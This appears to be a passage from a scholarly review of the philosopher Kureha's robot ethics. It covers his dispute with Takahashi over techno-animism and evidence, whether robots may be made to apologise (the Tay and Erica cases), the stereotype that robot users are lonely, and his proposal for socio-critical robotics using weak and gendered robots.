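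Kureha concludes that the tendency to treat robots like animals is common and usually harmless, so it calls for remedies only where it causes trouble. He thinks those cases are enough to show that nobody should simply praise it.

### The dispute with Takahashi

Kureha advised roboticists, in their own interest, to stop advertising techno-animism and collect evidence instead. Worried parents in Japan had once embraced a poorly supported theory of "game brain", and he expected similar scares about robots as robots became more common. Researchers who insisted on evidence would be better able to resist these scares. He called this approach evidence-based robotics, and said ethicists should also base their claims about robots, culture and harm on empirical and historical evidence.

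Takahashi, a professor at Rakuno Gakuen University, criticised the 2021 paper in a 2023 article on ethics between humans and non-humans, and summarises that criticism in *「人と人以外との倫理」をめぐって* ("On 'Ethics between Humans and Non-Humans'") (Takahashi 2025). Both authors reject the easy praise of techno-animism, but Takahashi thought that scholars were using "animism" in too many senses, and distinguished three. In the first, people do not distinguish the living from the non-living, or reality from fantasy. In the second, they distinguish living from non-living things but still think of nature in terms of a life force, and do not fully separate reality from fantasy. In the third, they draw both distinctions completely.

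Takahashi argued that techno-animism plainly exists in Japan but cannot by itself support any value judgement, because it gives everything the same standing. If a person, a dog, a robot and a dandelion are all much the same kind of being, it is hard to see why the person should have a duty to look after the others. Takahashi thought techno-animism might still contribute to a new ethics if contact with other ways of thinking transformed it, and added that scientific evidence helps describe the present situation but is not enough to build an ethics.

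Kureha (2023) replied sharply in *〈証拠に基づくロボット倫理〉の擁護* ("A Defence of Evidence-Based Robot Ethics"). He accused Takahashi of misreading him on the definition of techno-animism, on social theory and on the place of scientific evidence, and he questioned whether techno-animism could contribute to a new ethics at all. According to Takahashi, he also complained that the criticism left out both research in robotics and the worries about deception, psychological harm and exploitation. He did admit that he had not explained what counts as "evidence", or how a historian's evidence compares with an experimenter's, but said he did not mean only randomised trials.

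Takahashi's 2025 answer rests on the distinction between what is and what ought to be. Takahashi argues that Kureha moves from one to the other without explanation, as David Hume observed writers on morals doing. Whether the Japanese see souls in robots is a question of fact, but whether anyone should praise them for it is a question of value, which no survey can settle. Nor could science settle whether to judge actions by their results or by duties. Takahashi regards comparing other people's surveys as preparation for ethics, not ethics itself. Takahashi also makes good use of the admission about "evidence", since Kureha had put the word in his title.

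Takahashi is right that evidence alone cannot show what people ought to do, and that Kureha leaves his values largely unstated. When Kureha objects to exploitation, he assumes that it is wrong to profit from a lonely person's attachment. Hardly anyone would disagree, but this assumption is not based on survey data. On harder questions, such as whether a comforting illusion is bad for someone with dementia, the answer would depend on his unstated values.

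However, people usually recommend an attitude because of what they think it will achieve. Supporters of techno-animism say that it will ease the arrival of robots or close the gap between people and machines, and both claims can be checked against evidence. Despite Hume's point, a value judgement that rests on false factual premises is open to criticism. Kureha also separated the two questions more carefully than Takahashi acknowledges, since he set aside whether techno-animism fits the facts before asking whether it would be desirable.

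Takahashi misreads Kureha on an important point, taking the "friendly attitude" that surveys fail to support to mean the opinion that animism deserves praise. Kureha means friendliness towards artefacts. Whether people feel this is a factual question, as is whether they believe artefacts have souls. Takahashi accepts as fact that the Japanese have a distinctive animistic and friendly attitude and that it comes from tradition, but does not answer the attitude surveys or the forest history, so Kureha has the stronger case on those facts.

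Takahashi's remark that people can feel close to nature and still destroy it does affect the historical argument. If so, bare hills do not prove that the villagers who cut the trees felt no friendliness toward them. Nakamura's work on whale services is more relevant because it concerns what people felt, but it covers a much narrower range of cases.

Takahashi also notes that Kureha lists the dangers of techno-animism and then nearly withdraws them. This criticism is fair for deception and psychological harm, but not for exploitation. Kureha's argument against believing techno-animism theory is therefore stronger than his argument against the attitude itself.

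Kureha's 2024 article gives the most defensible version of evidence-based robot ethics. He asks scholars who warn about robots to rely on evidence about how people use them and the effects of each use, or at least to say when they have no such evidence. He does not claim that the evidence will determine which values to hold. Takahashi could accept this rule without retracting anything in the 2025 reply.

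### What Kureha says about robot minds and moral status

The findings about Japan deprive Gunkel of an example, but they do not refute the relational approach, because the argument that relations matter more than inner properties does not depend on one country's customs. Gunkel has since developed this argument in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), the last book of a trilogy. Shimizu (2025) reviews the book in *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Is a Robot a Person, a Thing or Something Else?").

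In the 2021 paper, Kureha writes that robots, at least existing ones, have no mental states such as affection or concern, unlike animals. Okuno had argued that people merely project minds onto dogs and cats too. Kureha rejects this in a note, arguing that comparative psychologists and ethologists have found ways to study animal minds despite the difficulty, and that Okuno dismisses their work without good reason.

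In another note, Kureha acknowledges that calling the destruction of robots "abuse" is open to objection, since existing robots presumably do not feel pain. He keeps the word because the research literature uses it, and declines to pursue the question. He does not say whether destroying a robot could wrong the robot or be bad for some other reason.

His later statements also concern present machines. In a November 2022 talk he said that current robots cannot bear responsibility for what they do. In the 2024 article he calls robot rights and the possibility of responsible or conscious robots unrealistic topics, given the technology of the time. He does not say in any of these texts what a machine would need to have moral status, and he neither accepts nor rejects the relational approach. His references to affection and pain, which are inner properties, are not enough to count him among its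 opponents. He mentions affection while explaining the charge of deception, and pain while questioning the word "abuse", and draws no conclusion about moral status from either.

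## Robot apologies, prejudice against robot users and critical robotics

Kureha's view that current robots cannot bear responsibility matters most in his work on apology, because a person who apologises accepts responsibility for something. Some machines already apologise. In an August 2023 talk, Kureha mentioned Amazon's Alexa, which is programmed to apologise whenever a user demands it, and ChatGPT, which apologises a lot. In *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, Kureha (2023) asks whether anyone should build machines that apologise.

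Engineers have reasons to want robots to apologize. Human-robot interaction (HRI) researchers have found that an apology from a robot can restore a user's trust after a mistake, though they had not yet shown that such apologies make people more forgiving. Handling complaints also exhausts workers, who have to control their own feelings, and some writers would give that job to robots.

### What an apology admits

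Kureha treats an apology as one of four ways people account for bad behaviour. Someone who apologises admits that they did it, that it was wrong and that they were responsible. Someone who makes an excuse denies responsibility, for instance by saying that their boss ordered it. A justification is a claim that the act was right, and a denial is a claim not to have done it.

Apologies often include regret, concern for the victim or a promise to do better, but Kureha does not count these as strictly necessary. Saying "sorry" is not enough to make an apology. Someone who is sorry that a friend had a bad day accepts no blame for it. A politician who is sorry "if" anyone took offence reduces the wrong to a matter of how the victim took it, which critics call a non-apology.

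Kureha uses "robot apology" to mean something that developers or operators do when they make a robot say sorry. He doesn't claim that today's robots apologise on their own account, and he leaves out remotely operated robots because a human operator can apologise through one. A robot feels no regret, so its apology cannot be sincere, but Kureha doesn't think this alone makes the apology impermissible, since insincere apologies are sometimes permissible.

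### The people behind the robot

He first objects that an apologising robot seems to accept blame it cannot bear, and so draws attention away from the people or company that should bear it.

Most philosophers would agree that current robots cannot be responsible. On the traditional view, a responsible agent must control its behaviour and know what it is doing, and it is doubtful that a machine running a program does either. Robert Sparrow adds that it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer. Other philosophers argue that as machines become more autonomous, a "responsibility gap" opens in which no human is clearly to blame. Kureha replies that a robot like Erica is not autonomous enough to create such a gap, and that when nobody can identify the person at fault, the organisation should take responsibility for the machine.

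The claim that apologies mislead people is less well supported. Studies show that people hold robots responsible to some extent, though less than humans. But Kureha's evidence that an apology makes people hold a robot more responsible is mostly the reasoning behind the design of the android Erica. Its designers had it apologise when it failed to recognise speech, so that it would take some of the blame for the failed conversation. If the trouble continued, it asked the user to speak more clearly, so that the user would take some too. This shows only what the designers intended, and Kureha himself presents the effect of an apology as a plausible conjecture.

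If people do shift the blame, the main harm is that nobody commits to putting things right. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner imagine a robot that injures a child in its care, apologises and promises to improve. The child may then trust it even though nobody has changed anything. A reviewer suggested that the robot could report each error to its developers, but Kureha answered that the listener still could not tell whether the developers had corrected it. He also mentions a longer-term worry that human apologies will mean less once robots apologise all the time.

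Kureha answered the charge of deception by arguing that users are only playing along, but he does not think this defence carries over to responsibility. In 2007, Heather Gray and colleagues found that people judge minds on two dimensions: experience, which includes emotion, and agency, which includes self-control and moral judgement. People are less reluctant to credit robots with agency than with experience, so a user may know that a robot feels nothing and still partly blame it.

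In May 2022, Kureha gave two reasons against a general ban on robot apologies. One was that people probably do not confuse robots with humans much. By November, he had replaced this reason with the argument that confusion about responsibility is sometimes harmless.

### Tay and Erica

In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread hate speech after users maliciously prompted it. Microsoft apologised and admitted on its blog that it had not tested the system well enough against vandalism. Kureha thinks Microsoft was right to apologise itself, because the harm was serious and an apology from Tay would have obscured the company's negligence, which the public needed to know about.

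Erica's case is very different. The android said "I'm sorry, I didn't hear what you said" and asked the user to repeat it. The user lost a few seconds, and nobody at the laboratory had done anything that called for regret. A reviewer objected that this was not really an apology. Kureha disagreed, partly because the designers meant Erica to accept some responsibility and partly because the Japanese phrase clearly sounds like an apology. He therefore accepts that the apology may mislead people about who is responsible, but thinks this does no serious harm. He compares it with a robot that praises itself for a good conversation and so takes credit that belongs to its makers.

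He adds that humans constantly apologise for things that are not their fault. The Japanese ski jumper Sara Takanashi apologised after officials at the 2022 Beijing Olympics disqualified her over her suit, and people debated whether she needed to. Some agencies hire out people to apologise for their clients. Kureha thinks it is unfair to hold robots to a standard we do not apply to each other.

This is the weaker of his two arguments. People's tolerance of needless human apologies does not make robot ones acceptable, and Kureha later criticises the practice he appeals to. The comparison is more useful against the worry that robots will make human apologies less meaningful, since people's own needless apologies already do that.

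For Kureha, whether a robot may apologize depends mainly on whether the apology does harm, so he decides case by case. He would ask how badly the people behind the robot behaved, how far users really believe the robot is to blame, and how much its apology affects what people do. Young children call for extra care because they may not be able to tell fiction from reality.

Tay and Erica are easy to tell apart by this test, but other cases would be harder. If a care robot fails to remind a resident to take a tablet and no harm follows, the result is trivial, but the manufacturer may have been careless and the resident may sincerely blame the robot. Kureha gives no rule for weighing these considerations. In the May 2022 talk he listed facts that would help, such as whether people would accept a robot's apology for something serious and whether reactions differ between cultures.

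### Copying bad habits

In an episode of the manga *Kochikame*, the policeman Ryotsu sells robots that malfunction, and sends a "Sorry Robot" to apologise at the press conference. The public is furious. Ryotsu had reasoned that such apologies are only a performance, and Kureha thinks he had a point about humans. If people apologise too readily for small things and avoid blame for serious wrongs, engineers who build robots that copy these manners will spread both habits.

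This is in tension with his acceptance of Erica's apology. He accepts it because the mistake was so small, but he also thinks that a mistake that small needs no apology, and that the android therefore helps to keep up a bad custom. He admits that there is no empirical evidence yet for this risk. It is also debatable whether the custom is bad. A quick "sorry" may take almost no effort and keep a conversation friendly, which is what Erica's designers wanted it for.

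Direct replies to Kureha's paper are hard to find, but others have since worked on the same question. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) examine the charge that apologies from chatbots are "bullshit". They point out that chatbots produce apologies by echoing what humans say, and see reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of linguistic or moral agent that can apologise. Kureha could agree with all of this, since his question is whether people may make a machine produce the words. But their argument challenges his view more in serious cases than in Erica's, where it matters little whether the apology is genuine.

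In *AI Apology* (2024), Harland, Dazeley and colleagues are more hopeful, treating apology as a way to repair relations between people and AI systems. The journal version, *AI apology* (2025), divides an apology into five elements: outcome, interaction, offence, recipient and offender. Kureha's objection concerns the offender, because the machine takes that role even though the real offender, if there is one, is a person or a company.

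### The stereotype of the lonely user

In the 2024 article, Kureha discusses how people view users of social robots. He defines a stereotype as an image of a group's members as all sharing some trait. It becomes prejudice when feelings such as contempt or pity come with it, and discrimination when it leads to unfair treatment. He focuses on the stereotype that robot users are lonely, either because they turned to robots out of loneliness or because robots made them lonely.

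He takes his model from the anime *Time of Eve*, in which young people who treat androids like humans are labelled "Android Holic", as if they were ill, though viewers never learn whether the illness exists. A passer-by in a television interview says they must be lonely and have no friends.

Kureha finds something similar in scholarly writing. Okada and Matsumoto's 2014 book *ロボットの悲しみ* ("The Sadness of Robots") opens with an old woman in a park, looking at the cherry blossom and talking to a cuddly robot in her arms. The sight pains the narrator, who imagines her solitude and sees her as a symbol of a society without ties. Writers on robot ethics often quote the scene. Kureha points out that she could be a former engineer who runs an IT company and knows well how she looks to others.

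Another example is the engineer Tomiyama's 2022 discussion of care robots, which draws on a *New Yorker* article. An 85-year-old man in the article enjoys teasing a robot dog, which Tomiyama says is undoubtedly relieving his loneliness. But the article never directly reports that the man is lonely. It only quotes his remark that the robot is just right for someone who has nobody else.

Such examples show that the stereotype exists among researchers, but not how common it is. Kureha's better evidence of a wider problem is a 2022 study by Dafna Burema, which found that the HRI literature often presents old people as dependent, bad with technology and a burden on others. Burema did not list loneliness among these traits, but Kureha reasonably regards the portrayal of old people as lonely as part of the same ageism.

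The evidence does not show that old people are especially lonely. In some studies loneliness is most common among the young and the old, and in others most common among the young and least common among the old. Kureha gives most weight to a 2021 meta-analysis by Chawla and colleagues, who concluded that about one older person in four experiences some loneliness, that severe and lasting loneliness is rare, and that loneliness does not increase with age. In a 2022 Japanese government survey, people in their twenties and thirties were most likely to report frequent or constant loneliness.

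Kureha distinguishes loneliness, a feeling, from isolation, a lack of contact that makes life difficult. Old people make up a large share of those who die alone in Japan, so it is reasonable to worry about their isolation, but an isolated person may not feel lonely.

These figures describe old people in general, and Kureha cites no survey of loneliness among robot users. He allows that lonely people might like robots more than other people do. If so, the stereotype would be partly true of robot users as a group, but still a poor guide to any one user. His argument is therefore strongest against writers who infer loneliness from age, and weaker against the general suspicion that lonely people buy robots.

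Besides hurting feelings, the assumption that old people are lonely may lead developers and officials to give care home residents robots they do not want. Kureha cites a 2023 survey in which nearly 70% of older respondents did not expect a robot to reduce their loneliness. He also fears that badly supported claims about robots damaging human relationships will lead people to treat users as sick. As a precedent, people talk freely of "smartphone addiction" although it is not officially recognized as an illness.

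In line with his evidence-based robot ethics, he asks researchers to check whether the intended users are lonely and want a robot, and to explain why they chose old people. He does not want researchers to stop helping lonely people or looking for harmful effects.

### Robots that question social values

Kureha did not have space in that article to discuss the stereotypes that designers build into female robots. He had already discussed them in his December 2023 talk on critical robotics, where he proposed that philosophers and engineers should use robots to challenge values that society takes for granted. Roboticists usually try to make something useful or to learn about humans by building something like them. When they try to make something useful, they tend to assume that society is already right about what is good.

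The idea comes from critical design, in which designers make objects that unsettle people's assumptions. Kureha thinks robots suit this purpose because people see themselves in them. One of his models is Marvin Minsky's "useless machine", which only switches itself off when someone switches it on. It satirizes the belief that machines must be useful.

Sofia Serholt and colleagues had already used the name "critical robotics" for research into the problems that robots may bring to society. Kureha wants to examine customs that predate robots, and in the apology paper he calls his version "socio-critical" to distinguish it from theirs. In *Designing with Fallibility*, Muravyov and Cila (2026) examine the methods and motives of research on robot failure, so they too criticize robotics rather than use robots to criticize society.

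Kureha's favourite example is the engineer Michio Okada's "weak robots". Okada's group built a rubbish bin that moves around and finds litter but cannot pick it up. It gestures towards the litter, and people nearby feel like helping. Kureha uses the bin to question the high value people put on doing things alone. Okada was mainly interested in robot design, so the social criticism is largely Kureha's reading, though a fair one. In a 2022 essay in the advertising studies journal アド・スタディーズ, Okada complains that engineers keep adding functions to machines, and describes the small pleasure of moving things out of the way of a struggling robot vacuum cleaner. His group at Toyohashi University of Technology was still designing learning environments around weak robots in 2024.

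Okada also co-edited the book in which the old woman in the park appears. Kureha does not accuse the editors of being unusually prejudiced, and notes that in 2014 there was less research on loneliness and little discussion of the stereotype.

Kureha himself proposes a robot that never apologises. By refusing to say sorry for trifles, it would make people wonder why they expect apologies. In November 2022 he noted that most robots don't apologise anyway, so this one would have to seem able to apologise but unwilling to, without leading users to trust it too much. He admits that he doesn't know how to design one that people would accept. In August 2023 he also suggested a robot that blatantly dodges blame, as a satire on non-apologies. Users might just find either robot rude, and a company that would rather not admit its mistakes might want to sell one.

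### Gendered robots and children

Designers often give robots with female features jobs such as care or secretarial work, and critics fear that this strengthens the belief that such work belongs to women. Some propose leaving gender out of the design, while others propose having robots object to sexist remarks or take on roles that go against the stereotype.

Kureha supports the last option with an experiment by Song-Nichols and Young (2020), in *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping*. They showed 45 children aged six to eight a roughly 90-second video of three female robots. Twenty-four of the children saw a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, and the other 21 saw a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary. Before and after the video, the children answered 36 questions such as whether only men, only women or both should be plumbers.

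The share of stereotyped answers fell from 46% to 41% among children who saw the unconventional robots and rose from 46% to 52% among those who saw the conventional ones. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the jobs and activities shown in the video.

The changes and the sample were small, and the robots were cartoons, which Kureha does not mention in his slides. Song-Nichols and Young acknowledge that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have had the same effect, and that the effect may not have lasted. The experiment is good evidence that a short film can shift children's answers for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence of how a real robot would affect them.

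### ELSI, value-sensitive design and two objections

Kureha thinks that ELSI work gives philosophers too small a role, in which they end up either raising objections or approving what the engineers have already decided. He also points out that many problems blamed on technology, such as discrimination by algorithms, already existed in society. One large Japanese research programme promises to develop remotely operated avatars with due regard for "social conventions" (社会通念). Kureha retorts that a philosopher's job is to doubt what everyone takes for granted, not to teach conventions.

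Kureha has a similar complaint about value-sensitive design, in which engineers design products to respect values such as privacy, autonomy and sustainability. They start from the values that the people affected want, and he wants someone to question those values too. His approach does differ from value-sensitive design, but less sharply than he claims. Freedom from bias is one of the standard values in value-sensitive design, so a designer following it could also build a female construction robot. The robot that never apologises shows the difference better, because hardly any user would ask for it.

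One objection is that critical robotics is moralism, in which designers force their values on everyone else. Kureha replies that he wants to raise questions, not impose answers, and that technologies carry values whether or not anyone intends it, so it is better to discuss them openly. This reply works for the rubbish bin, which people can ignore, but it fits the experiment with children poorly, because they changed their answers without anyone inviting them to think about gender. A robot that corrects stereotypes this way is steering people, even if the result is good.

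The other objection is that people hostile to gender equality could build robots to promote their own views. The experiment supports this worry, because the conventional robots strengthened the stereotypes about as much as the others weakened them. Kureha proposes public workshops in which citizens comment on what a robot should call into question and come to understand why. The workshops would restrain well-meaning developers, but someone who wanted to spread prejudice could skip them. Citizens may also defend the conventions that the robot is supposed to challenge.

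Kureha planned to settle some of this by experiment. Ethicists would choose what to question, philosophers of technology and designers would turn the idea into a robot design, and roboticists would build the robot and test its effect. He does not appear to have published any such experiment by mid-2026. PhilPeople lists none, although it leaves out his Japanese papers. The last project that KAKEN lists for him has ended, and he no longer works in a robotics laboratory, so he would need partners who do.
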